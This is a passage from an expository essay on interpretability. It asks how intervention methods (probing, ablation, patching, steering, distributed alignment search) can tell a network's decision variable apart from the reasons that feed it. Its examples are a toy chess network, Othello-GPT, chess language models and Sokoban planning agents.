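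A learned bias may reflect experience, so it can have some bearing on a move's merits. Perhaps A is an early queen move, and training produced the −0.25 because such moves usually turn out slightly worse. Those who reject the distinction can point out that a player who said "moves like that tend to go badly" would be giving a reason. But the network adds the same −0.25 whether or not the queen is in danger, and it need not represent the generalisation that a player could state and reconsider. Training explains why the network has the bias, but that does not make the bias a consideration about this position.

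They could also quote Davidson against the distinction. His favourable attitudes include a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, which a man might give in to without ever thinking it worth doing. He also allows that someone who acts "for no reason" may simply have no reason beyond wanting to do it. The bias might then count as a bare desire for B, and so as a reason, but one that explains very little, since the answer to "Why B?" would only be that the network is biased towards B.

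A more radical reply is that the weight on forks is as brute as the bias, because nothing in the toy network represents forks as good; they only raise a number. On a strict view this is correct. *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* argues that a motivating reason must be represented *as* counting in favour of the action. *F* represents only that there is a fork, so by that standard the toy network has no reasons. Even so, *F* differs from the bias because it depends on the position and can be wrong about it. A researcher who wants to predict how the network will respond to a different position needs to distinguish the two, whether or not *F* counts as a reason.

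A cause may represent something relevant to the move and still not be a reason for it. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, discusses Davidson's example of a climber holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows that he could loosen his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, although he never chooses to let go. His desire and belief cause the movement that they would have given him a reason to make, but he does not make it for that reason. Something similar could happen in a network that rescales its activations at every layer. A strong fork feature might shrink the other numbers on its square and so happen to raise A's logit. Removing the feature would then lower the logit, even though no later layer had used the information that A forks.

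## How can interventions tell a decision variable from the reasons that feed it?

When move A exposes the king and has no advantages, the toy network's margin *d* is −1.75, and the network plays B. Overwriting *F*, the record of a fork, with a 1 raises the margin to 0.25, and the network plays A. Overwriting *d* itself with 0.25 also makes the network play A. The first intervention changes a reason and the second changes the decision variable, but both make the network switch from B to A. To tell the two apart, researchers have to combine several methods and measure more than which move the network plays.

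### Reading, removing, replacing and adding activations

Write *h* for the list of activations at one layer. A linear probe estimates a property from them as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

A researcher fits the probe's weights *w* and constant *b* on positions where the answer is known, then tests the probe on new positions. Because these weights are not part of the network, a high score does not show that the network uses the information.

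Recordings alone can be a poor guide to what affects a choice. In neuroscience research on perceptual choice, where the term "decision variable" comes from, Katz and colleagues (2016) silenced a brain area with decision-related signals and found little effect on choices. Someone who had only recorded from the area might well have expected a large effect.

Ablation tests for use by removing information. If the information lies along a direction *v* of length 1, the researcher subtracts that part of the activations:

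$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

This sets the value along *v* to zero. Researchers often set it to its average over many positions instead, which can change the result. Suppose that A forks and does nothing else, so the margin is 1.75. Setting *F* to 0 lowers the margin to −0.25, and the network switches to B. But if A forks in 30% of all positions, the average of *F* is 0.3, and setting *F* to 0.3 leaves a margin of 0.35, so the network still plays A. Both ablations erase the information about whether there is a fork, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the network needed it.

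Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with values from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher saves one component's output during that run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the component's output with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where the landmark is.

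In chess, the pair of positions used determines what a patch can reveal. Two unrelated positions differ in so many activations that it is hard to attribute an effect to any particular difference. Jenner and colleagues therefore made small changes to a position and kept those that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected a weaker network.

A patch can also be limited to one direction. To patch from run 1 into run 2 along *v*, the researcher computes

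$$h_2' = h_2 + (h_1 \cdot v - h_2 \cdot v)\,v$$

The value along *v* now comes from run 1, and everything at right angles to *v* stays as it was in run 2.

Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction, without copying a value from any particular run:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Researchers often take *v* to be the difference between the average activations of two groups, such as positions with and without a fork. Steering shows how the rest of the network responds to a push along *v*, but that push can be much larger than anything that occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

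### Swapping values to test a hypothesis

An interchange intervention is a patch whose result the researcher predicts. The researcher first proposes a simple algorithm that the network might follow, such as "compute the margin, then play A if it is positive". They choose a base input and a source input, and work out what the algorithm would do on the base input if one of its variables had the value from the source. They then make the corresponding swap in the network and check whether its output matches the prediction. The share of swaps that match is the interchange intervention accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes this approach as proposing the algorithm first, then searching for its variables inside the network.

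Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate the idea on a tiny network that outputs "true" only if its inputs P and Q are both true. Changing the value of one hidden unit shows that the network does not store P in its first hidden unit and Q in its second. The test runs the network on an input where P is false and Q is true, but gives the first unit the value it has when both are true. If the units stored P and Q separately in this way, the output would become "true", but it stays "false". Running the network on ordinary inputs and checking its answers would not reveal this, because it answers all of them correctly.

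Each hidden unit mixes P and Q because the network's weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the hidden values back, swaps the first coordinate, and then reapplies the 20-degree rotation, the output becomes "true", as predicted.

In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it. The intervention is

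$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P R h_{\text{source}} + (I - P) R h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here *R* is the rotation, *P* keeps the coordinates to swap and sets the others to zero, and *I* − *P* does the reverse. The search repeatedly adjusts *R* to bring the network's outputs after each swap closer to the algorithm's predictions, while the network's weights stay frozen. The researcher chooses how many coordinates to swap, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns that number too.

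Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They proposed that the network first checks each pair and then compares the two results. In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, the outputs after swaps along the learned directions matched this algorithm's 100% of the time, compared with 60% for a search through groups of individual units. They also tested a rival algorithm that stores the first object and makes all the comparisons later, which scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

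They then checked whether these directions represented the result of a comparison or just the objects compared. A second search, inside the coordinates that represented whether the first pair matched, looked for a part that stored the first object, and scored only 51%. The outcome was different in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. There, DAS had found coordinates that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But these coordinates split almost perfectly into a part for each word, with scores of 97% to 98%, so they stored the two words separately rather than the entailment between them.

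A chess researcher could make the same mistake, because editing activations that store the fork, the pawn and the king's safety together will change the move as reliably as editing activations that store the margin.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

A reason may affect the output through the supposed decision variable or by some other route. To see the difference, suppose that a later layer of the toy network applies a second penalty for exposing the king. The final margin is then

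$$y = d - 0.5K$$

In a position where A forks and leaves the king safe, *d* and *y* are both 1.75. If A also exposed the king, *d* would fall to 0.25 and *y* to −0.25, and the network would switch to B. The change of −2 in *y* is the total effect of exposing the king.

To find the direct effect, the researcher exposes the king but holds *d* at 1.75. The final margin falls only to 1.25, a direct effect of −0.5. To find the indirect effect, they leave the king safe but set *d* to 0.25, the value it would have had with the king exposed. The final margin also becomes 0.25, an indirect effect of −1.5. Write *Y*(*k*, *d*) for the final margin when *K* is *k* and the candidate has the value *d*, and *D*(*k*) for the value that the candidate takes when left alone. Then

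$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= Y(1, D(1)) - Y(0, D(0)) \\
\text{direct} &= Y(1, D(0)) - Y(0, D(0)) \\
\text{indirect} &= Y(0, D(1)) - Y(0, D(0))
\end{aligned}$$

This way of measuring effects is called mediation analysis. Here *d* mediates three quarters of the king's effect. In the original toy network, *d* mediates the whole effect because there is no second penalty.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the final margin is a sum. Effects on probability would not add up. A's probability starts at 85%. The direct effect lowers it by about 7 percentage points and the indirect effect by 29, which makes 36, but the total effect is 41. This is one reason to measure margins or log odds. A direct effect of zero in one position does not rule out routes around *d*, since two routes could cancel each other there but not in another position.

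### A four-step test

These methods combine into a procedure for testing whether some activation is a decision variable:

1. Decode the candidate, by checking that a probe can read the margin from it in new positions.
2. Swap it between positions in which the network makes opposite choices. The move should follow the swapped value, while probes for the reasons give the same readings as before.
3. Swap it between positions with equal margins but different reasons. Nothing should change.
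4. Hold it fixed and vary a reason. The output should stay the same.

Decoding rules out little, since a linear probe can calculate the margin from *F*, *M* and *K* before the network has combined them.

The swap between opposite choices uses one position where A only exposes the king, with a margin of −1.75, and another where A only forks, with a margin of 1.75. Replacing the first position's margin with 1.75 makes the network play A, even though probes still detect nothing in the move's favour: no fork, no pawn and an exposed king. Patching *F* instead would also make the network play A, but the probe for forks would change from 0 to 1. Checking the probes matters in a real network because the reasons and the decision may share the same list of 768 numbers, so a careless swap can carry both across.

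In the next example, exposing the king lowers the margin by 1.0 instead of 1.5, so that different reasons can produce equal margins. Winning a pawn then gives a margin of 0.75, and so does forking while exposing the king. Swapping *d* between these positions leaves both margins unchanged. Swapping *F* raises the first margin to 2.75 and lowers the second to −1.25. Only the second of these changes flips the move, so the researcher has to look at the margin as well as the move to detect both.

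Real positions rarely have exactly equal margins. A researcher would have to pair positions with closely matched margins and compare the small change from swapping the candidate decision variable with the change from swapping a reason. Swapping an activation that the network ignores would also change nothing, so a lack of change is informative only if swapping the same activation between positions with opposite choices flipped the move.

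The final test exposes the king while holding *d* at 1.75. This doesn't change the final margin in the original network, but it lowers the margin by 0.5 in the version with a second penalty. This shows that *d* is only an intermediate step toward the decision in that version.

The table compares *d* with three things a researcher might mistake for it. One is the sum 2*F* + *M*, which a network could compute before it subtracts the penalty for the king.

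| Candidate | Swapped between opposite choices | Swapped between equal margins | Held fixed while reasons vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* | Can flip the move, but changes a reason | Margin changes | *M* and *K* still have effects |
| 2*F* + *M* | Can flip the move, reasons unchanged | Margin changes | *K* still has an effect |
| *F*, *M* and *K* together | Flips the move, but changes the reasons | No change | No effect |
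| *d* | Flips the move, reasons unchanged | No change | No effect |

The test could not distinguish *d* from the three reasons taken together if it did not require the reasons to stay unchanged. The second search that Geiger and colleagues ran inside their coordinates can also distinguish them. If part of the candidate stores the fork by itself, the candidate is a collection of reasons.

The final logits pass trivially, so the procedure is worth running only on earlier activations. Once researchers have found a decision variable, they can look for the reasons that feed it by changing one consideration at a time and measuring how much the variable changes.

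### Activations that never occur in play

An intervention can put the network into a state that no board position produces, and later layers may then respond in ways they never do during a game. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a class of inputs whose natural activations fill a disc of radius *r*. Combining the first coordinate of one natural point with the second coordinate of another can give a point at distance *r*√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc. They measured similar departures from the natural activations in experiments with three common intervention methods, including a version of DAS.

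The departure itself can produce the result. Grant and colleagues constructed a small circuit in which three hidden units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. The class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third hidden unit is inactive on all four inputs.

We can steer a class B input towards class A by adding the difference between the two averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The input (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the score rises from 0 to 0.5. The circuit now outputs class A, as intended, but the whole score comes from the third unit, so the steering has flipped the decision through a route that the circuit never uses to recognise class A.

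If the steered input is moved to the nearest point between the two natural class A inputs, the score returns to 0. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the unnatural state caused the flip. But the correction is imperfect, because the circuit also never receives the halfway point between two class A inputs, and does not assign it to class A.

Some departures from natural states do not matter, because a change along a direction that later layers ignore cannot affect the output. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim. They also added a term to DAS that penalises unnatural states. A small penalty made the states more natural without reducing accuracy, and in artificial tasks the resulting directions worked better on inputs unlike those used to find them. They do not claim that the penalty removes every hidden route.

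The four-step test cannot avoid the problem altogether, because it swaps the margin between opposite choices while leaving the reasons alone. This deliberately creates a mismatch, such as a margin of 1.75 for a move that only exposes the king. The mismatch is harmless in the toy network because nothing after *d* depends on the reasons, but a real network might respond to the mismatch itself. Swapping between positions with equal margins avoids this mismatch, so a candidate that passes both tests is more convincing than one that passes only the four-step test.

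### Later layers that compensate

An ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other components may make up for its loss. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier research on large language models in which ablating one component activated backup components that were normally dormant. By itself, the result from Katz and colleagues doesn't show whether the silenced area was unnecessary for the choices or other areas made up for its loss.

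Suppose a later layer of the toy network recalculates the margin from *F*, *M* and *K* whenever *d* is exactly 0. Ablating *d* by setting it to 0 would then leave the move unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network does not use *d*. Swapping in −1.75 from another position would make the network play B, which would show that it does use *d*.

A more elaborate backup could correct a swapped value too. The researcher can test for this by repeating the ablation or swap while holding the suspected backup at its pre-intervention values, so that it cannot react. Freezing every later component would not work, because it would also block the ordinary route from *d* to the output.

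### Patches that create their own route

Makelov and colleagues describe a problem specific to patching along a direction. For a patch to succeed, the activation along that direction must differ between the two runs, and changing it must be able to change the output. These two properties can come from unrelated sources.

Imagine a layer with two activations. The first is +1 when A forks and −1 when it does not, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but later layers would raise A's logit if it became positive. With a fork, the activations are (1, 0), and without one they are (−1, 0). Neither activation explains the network's choices. Now patch from the fork position into the other along the diagonal direction between them,

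$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1)$$

The value along *v* is 1/√2 with the fork and −1/√2 without it. The patch adds the difference, √2, times *v*, so the activations change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second activation, which was 0 in both runs, is now positive, and A's logit rises. The patch has converted an unused signal into an active one, but a researcher could mistake this for finding where the network uses the fork.

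Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case of the illusion in a language model that works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. DAS produced a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the order of the two names, but earlier research had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that carried the same information and passed further tests, and they argue that patches there are less prone to the illusion.

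One way to identify an illusion is to split a direction into a part that the next set of weights ignores and a part that affects their output. If patching along only the second part has a much smaller effect than patching along the full direction, the full direction counts as an illusion.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that this criterion rejects correct answers. It uses an example from Makelov and colleagues, a network that copies its input *x*. The three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output comes entirely from the third unit. If the input is 1 and the third unit receives its value from a run with input 5, the network outputs 5, as it should. But the direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), includes a part that the output weights ignore, (0, −0.4,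 0.8). Patching only along the remaining part gives 1.8. The criterion would therefore label the third unit an illusion, even though only that unit contributes to the output.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from the language model. The directions in its feed-forward layers changed the answer as predicted in at most 4.2% of swaps, while the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much the logits of the two names changed, and these can change substantially even when the answer stays the same.

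Their first objection seems right, because a direction can be faithful and still include a part that has no effect through the next weights. But it does not show that misleading patches are harmless, and later research found misleading patches that don't rely on such weak effects. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looked for a "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. If the model has such a variable, replacing its value in 27 + 64 with its value in 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using only rotations had not found the variable, but swaps made with a slightly more flexible linear mapping worked well.

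Sutter and colleagues then moved the activations around the two-dimensional plane that the mapping had found and recorded the model's answers. Problems with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answers changed along the other. For comparison, they ran the same test on whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, a variable that the language model Pythia-1B does appear to use. The activations for singular and plural subjects were already in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively.

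Removing the two carry dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The drop is slightly larger than the variation among the random pairs, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that backup components could have hidden a larger one, so the plot is stronger evidence than the removal test. A chess researcher could check a candidate decision variable the same way as the plot does, by testing whether positions in which the network prefers A already lie on the side that makes it play A.

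### Mappings that do the network's work

If the mapping from activations to variables can take any form, a search can find a variable that the network doesn't use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unrestricted mapping can match any algorithm to any network that solves the same task, under certain assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output is reachable from every layer.

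If each chess position has its own pattern of activations, a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the position, calculate what the proposed algorithm would do after a swap, and supply activations that lead to that move. The intervention would then work perfectly even if the network contained nothing like the algorithm's variables.

Such mappings can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues took untrained language models, which could not work out who receives something in a sentence, and searched them for an algorithm that solves this task. Their non-linear mappings reached 100% accuracy on the swaps, but accuracy was low for names that were not in the mappings' training data. The mappings had evidently learned something about particular names.

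Restricting the search to linear mappings avoids the general result. This restriction may exclude little that matters, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, linear mappings approached perfect accuracy only as the network learned the task. But those mappings sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did, so they may have been doing part of the task themselves. The carry experiment shows that linear mappings can mislead in other ways.

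Geiger and colleagues tested their method, DAS, on untrained networks. It could not make the outputs follow the proposed algorithm when the hidden layer was small, but it increasingly could when the layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because there was more random structure to exploit. A researcher who finds a decision variable in a chess network should therefore repeat the search on an untrained copy, and test the original result on kinds of position not used in the search.

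## Can a model's picture of the board, or its plan, be edited so that its moves follow?

A researcher can change a network's move by editing its record of the position or its plan. In the toy network, editing the record would be like changing a fact that determines whether move A forks, and the network would still have to weigh A against B. Editing the plan changes the course of action and leaves the recorded position as it was. Researchers have edited board records mainly in language models that play Othello and chess, and plans mainly in agents that play Sokoban.

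### Tracking an Othello board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied but does not directly show whose discs are on them.

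In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Another copy, trained on games using only three of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

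They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misread more than 20% of squares at every layer, only slightly fewer than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of computation misread as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Let *m* be +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

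$$c = t \times m$$

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can read *t* or *m* from the activations but cannot multiply them, so a linear probe for colour fails even if both are easy to read. A non-linear probe can multiply them. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy for mine, yours and empty, but stayed at about 75% for black, white and empty. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares both with a baseline that uses where discs were placed but does not track which ones have flipped. The colour probe does no better than this baseline, while the mine/yours probe closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

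To test whether the model uses its record of the board, both groups edited one square in that record and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had ten legal moves, they took the model's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their non-linear probe read the new board, which reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model was not just recalling positions from its training.

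Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a direction to the activations. They measured an average of 0.10 errors per position after changing a disc's owner and 0.02 after erasing a disc. Each illegal move on the model's list replaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means 0.10 errors is about one wrong move in 20 positions.

Editing a single layer may not be enough. In an example from Li and colleagues, the next layer changed the disc back because it also used information the edit had not reached. They therefore repeated the edit at every later layer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper, on which several layers gradually write down the board while others are already using it.

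Later research extended these findings to other models and rules. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they had learned very similar board features. *MetaOthello* (2026) examines models that learned more than one version of the game. A probe trained under one set of rules could be used to edit the models' representation of the board under another set almost as effectively as a probe trained on that second set. This suggests that the models represent the board fairly separately from the rules they apply to it.

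### A board fact comes before the choice

These edits change which moves Othello-GPT treats as legal. They cannot show how it chooses between legal moves, because the version trained on random games never had to choose between them. In those games, a good legal move is as likely as a bad one, so knowing how good a move is doesn't help predict whether it will be played.

Even in a model that plays to win, a disc's owner would be an input to the decision. The same disc can make one move legal and another more profitable, but who owns it is not a reason for any move until the network combines that fact with the rules and some measure of what is good. The toy network's *F*, which records whether A forks, would have to be computed from facts about where the pieces stand. Editing such a fact can change the move by changing the considerations for and against it, whereas a decision variable must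 be able to change the move while those considerations stay the same.

Li and colleagues came closer to identifying reasons by editing one square at a time in the model's picture of the board and measuring how far the probability of its top move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. The top moves of a second model, trained on championship games between people, also depended on many other squares, as we would expect if it had learned some strategy. These measurements show which squares mattered but not why. They may also be less accurate for the second model, since even the best non-linear probe misread about 9% of the squares in that model.

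The model probably does not rely only on its record of the board to find legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the model often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most of the remaining empty squares may be legal by then, so a cruder calculation could be enough. Editing the board late in the game still worked, with 0.112 errors instead of 1.988. The model therefore seems to use both methods, or to make a rough prediction first and correct it with the board.

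### Pieces and playing strength in a chess model

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) repeated the approach with 16 million chess games played by people on Lichess. The models read the written record of a game one character at a time and predict the next character. The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the lowest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300.

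Linear probes identified which of 13 possible states each square was in with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. Karvonen then found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from the model's activations, without changing the written record of the game. He did this in 5,000 positions and sampled five moves in each. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the moves were legal on a board with the piece missing, mostly because the model kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal on that board. In one example, deleting a pawn on c2 also made the model's representation of the other pawns less distinct, and side effects like this may explain some of the failures.

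Karvonen's test also measures whether moves are legal, not whether they are good. To show more convincingly that the edited fact had become a reason, one could delete a piece that shields the king and see whether the model starts defending against the new threat.

Karvonen then edited the model's representation of player skill. Knowing a player's strength helps to predict the next move, but his model, unlike Maia-3, has to infer it from the moves. Probes distinguished games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network.

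Karvonen made a steering direction by averaging the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak players. He applied it throughout new games against Stockfish, some of which began with 20 random moves. The table gives the larger model's score, counting a draw as half a win.

| Start of the game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
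| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Adding the skill direction helped much more in games that opened with random moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players, so the model was probably predicting weak play to match. The added direction restored much of the playing strength the model already had.

Skill affects how the model gets from a board to a move throughout the game, so it is more like a lasting disposition, such as the tendency to bring the queen out early, than a board fact or a choice. Beginners and masters can reach the same position, and a skill level doesn't single out any move. The scores do not show how the edit works. It might make the model give more weight to considerations that it already represents, such as an undefended piece, or it might just lower the probability of moves that beginners often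 play.

### Plans on the Sokoban grid

In Sokoban, the player walks around an 8 × 8 grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned by trial and error, without an explicit model of how its actions would change the board. Before each action, its network runs through its three recurrent layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Every layer keeps 32 numbers for each square and carries them over to the next tick.

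Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might plan with two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". Both facts concern the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers could determine them only after the agent had finished a puzzle.

Linear probes that used only the numbers stored at one square predicted both facts far better than probes that used the raw board. Including the neighbouring squares barely improved the predictions, which suggests the network stores each step of the plan at the square where that step will happen.

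When drawn as arrows on the grid, the probes' readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some puzzles, the agent first traced a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. To test beyond these individual examples, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The readings predicted its later behaviour more accurately as the ticks passed.

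To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without an edit, the agent took the short route. They added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction such as the one for "right" at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random directions of similar size.

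| Layer edited | Walking route, trained probe | Walking route, random | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between sets of random directions. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can sometimes drive the agent off it. The trained directions worked much better. The researchers marked only the start of the long route and the agent worked out the rest, so these edits did more than force a single action.

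These puzzles were simple and made by hand. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested an agent of the same design on difficult standard puzzles. Their probe for box directions predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But when they edited the agent's representation of a box's direction, the agent followed the edit in only 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked.

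Edits often failed when the new push would have left the box stuck. When the researchers stopped enforcing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. The researchers suggest both problems may arise because they edited only one square, so the rest of the grid still contained information that contradicted the new plan.

### How one route beats another

In 2024 the group found no mechanism for comparing plans, and concluded with low confidence that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the most valuable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described one way that routes compete. They examined the network's weights and its 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, and identified 59 path channels, which store where the agent or a box will move. For example, a high value in a box-down channel at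 some square means that the agent will push a box down from there.

To check these labels, they erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. There were more path channels than other channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered it by 41.3%.

The network builds routes with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. Some kernels start a route next to a box or a target. Others extend it one square at a time in the same direction, and weaker ones allow it to turn. As a result, routes tend to continue straight until something stops them.

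Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The kernels that extend a route can also carry a negative value back along it, weakening the route so that an alternative can replace it. In one large puzzle, a route growing backward from the target ran into a wall, and the network abandoned that branch and found another. When the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network's plan went through the wall.

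If two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other. Suppose a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are active at first, with similar values at the box's square. If "down" is slightly stronger, it lowers the value for "right", which then suppresses "down" less, until only one route remains. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

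Only the channels for imminent moves compete in this way. Separate long-term channels store later moves, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square now and another box down from the same square later. The researchers found the extension kernels and the winner-takes-all mechanism in four other networks they had trained independently.

### Is the plan a decision variable?

The best candidate is the set of short-term path channels at a box's square, where the directions compete. These channels show which direction is ahead, and information about walls and targets affects the agent's actions through them. They also come close to a commitment, which a bare margin lacks, because a small initial advantage grows into a clear win and the network then acts on the winning direction.

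The candidate passes the decoding test, since the path channels predict later moves. It also does fairly well when researchers change the plan without changing the puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels in 10,000 steps of play to try to make the agent take a different action. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probes. The researchers attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the channels that hold only the next action worked in up to 99.7% of cases, but those channels are so close to the output that editing them is not much more informative than editing the final logits.

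These edits may change the network's reasons for a move as well as its choice. The network receives the true board again at every tick, so its input still contains the walls and boxes. But obstacles also act by putting negative values in the path channels, so marking a route as "never" may work much like falsely reporting a wall. A cleaner edit would change only the balance between two open routes at the square where they divide.

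Two tests remain to be done. One would swap path values between puzzles that favour the same direction equally strongly but for different reasons. The other would move a wall while holding the path values fixed. The Sokoban experiments were designed for other purposes and do not settle what either test would show. Some edits failed on difficult puzzles because information elsewhere on the grid sometimes prevented the agent from following the edited step. That information might have repaired the plan, or it might have affected the action without going through the path channels. The path channels contain a plan that the agent uses, and probably a decision variable for some choices between routes, but the evidence does not show that every consideration affects the move through them, and the failed edits give some reason to doubt it.

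Even a complete reading of the winning plan would not explain why it won. A route down and then right might win because the alternative was blocked or because of a built-in bias. In the example with two equally good routes, the weights slightly favour "down" over "right", which breaks the tie, much as the constant −0.25 can in the toy network.

The agent usually takes the shorter of two open routes because the network extends each route by only a few squares per tick, so the shorter one usually connects the box to the target first and then suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not encode length at all, even though the agent loses 0.1 points for every step in training, which would be a reason to give longer routes lower values. They used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

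The preference for short routes is therefore what Cummins called control-implicit information, which depends on the order in which things happen. We can truthfully say that the agent chose a route because it was shorter, but a probe for "this route is shorter" might find nothing that the network used to choose. In Chalmers's terms, we could use a mechanism log to explain the preference, though there might be nothing to record in a reason log.

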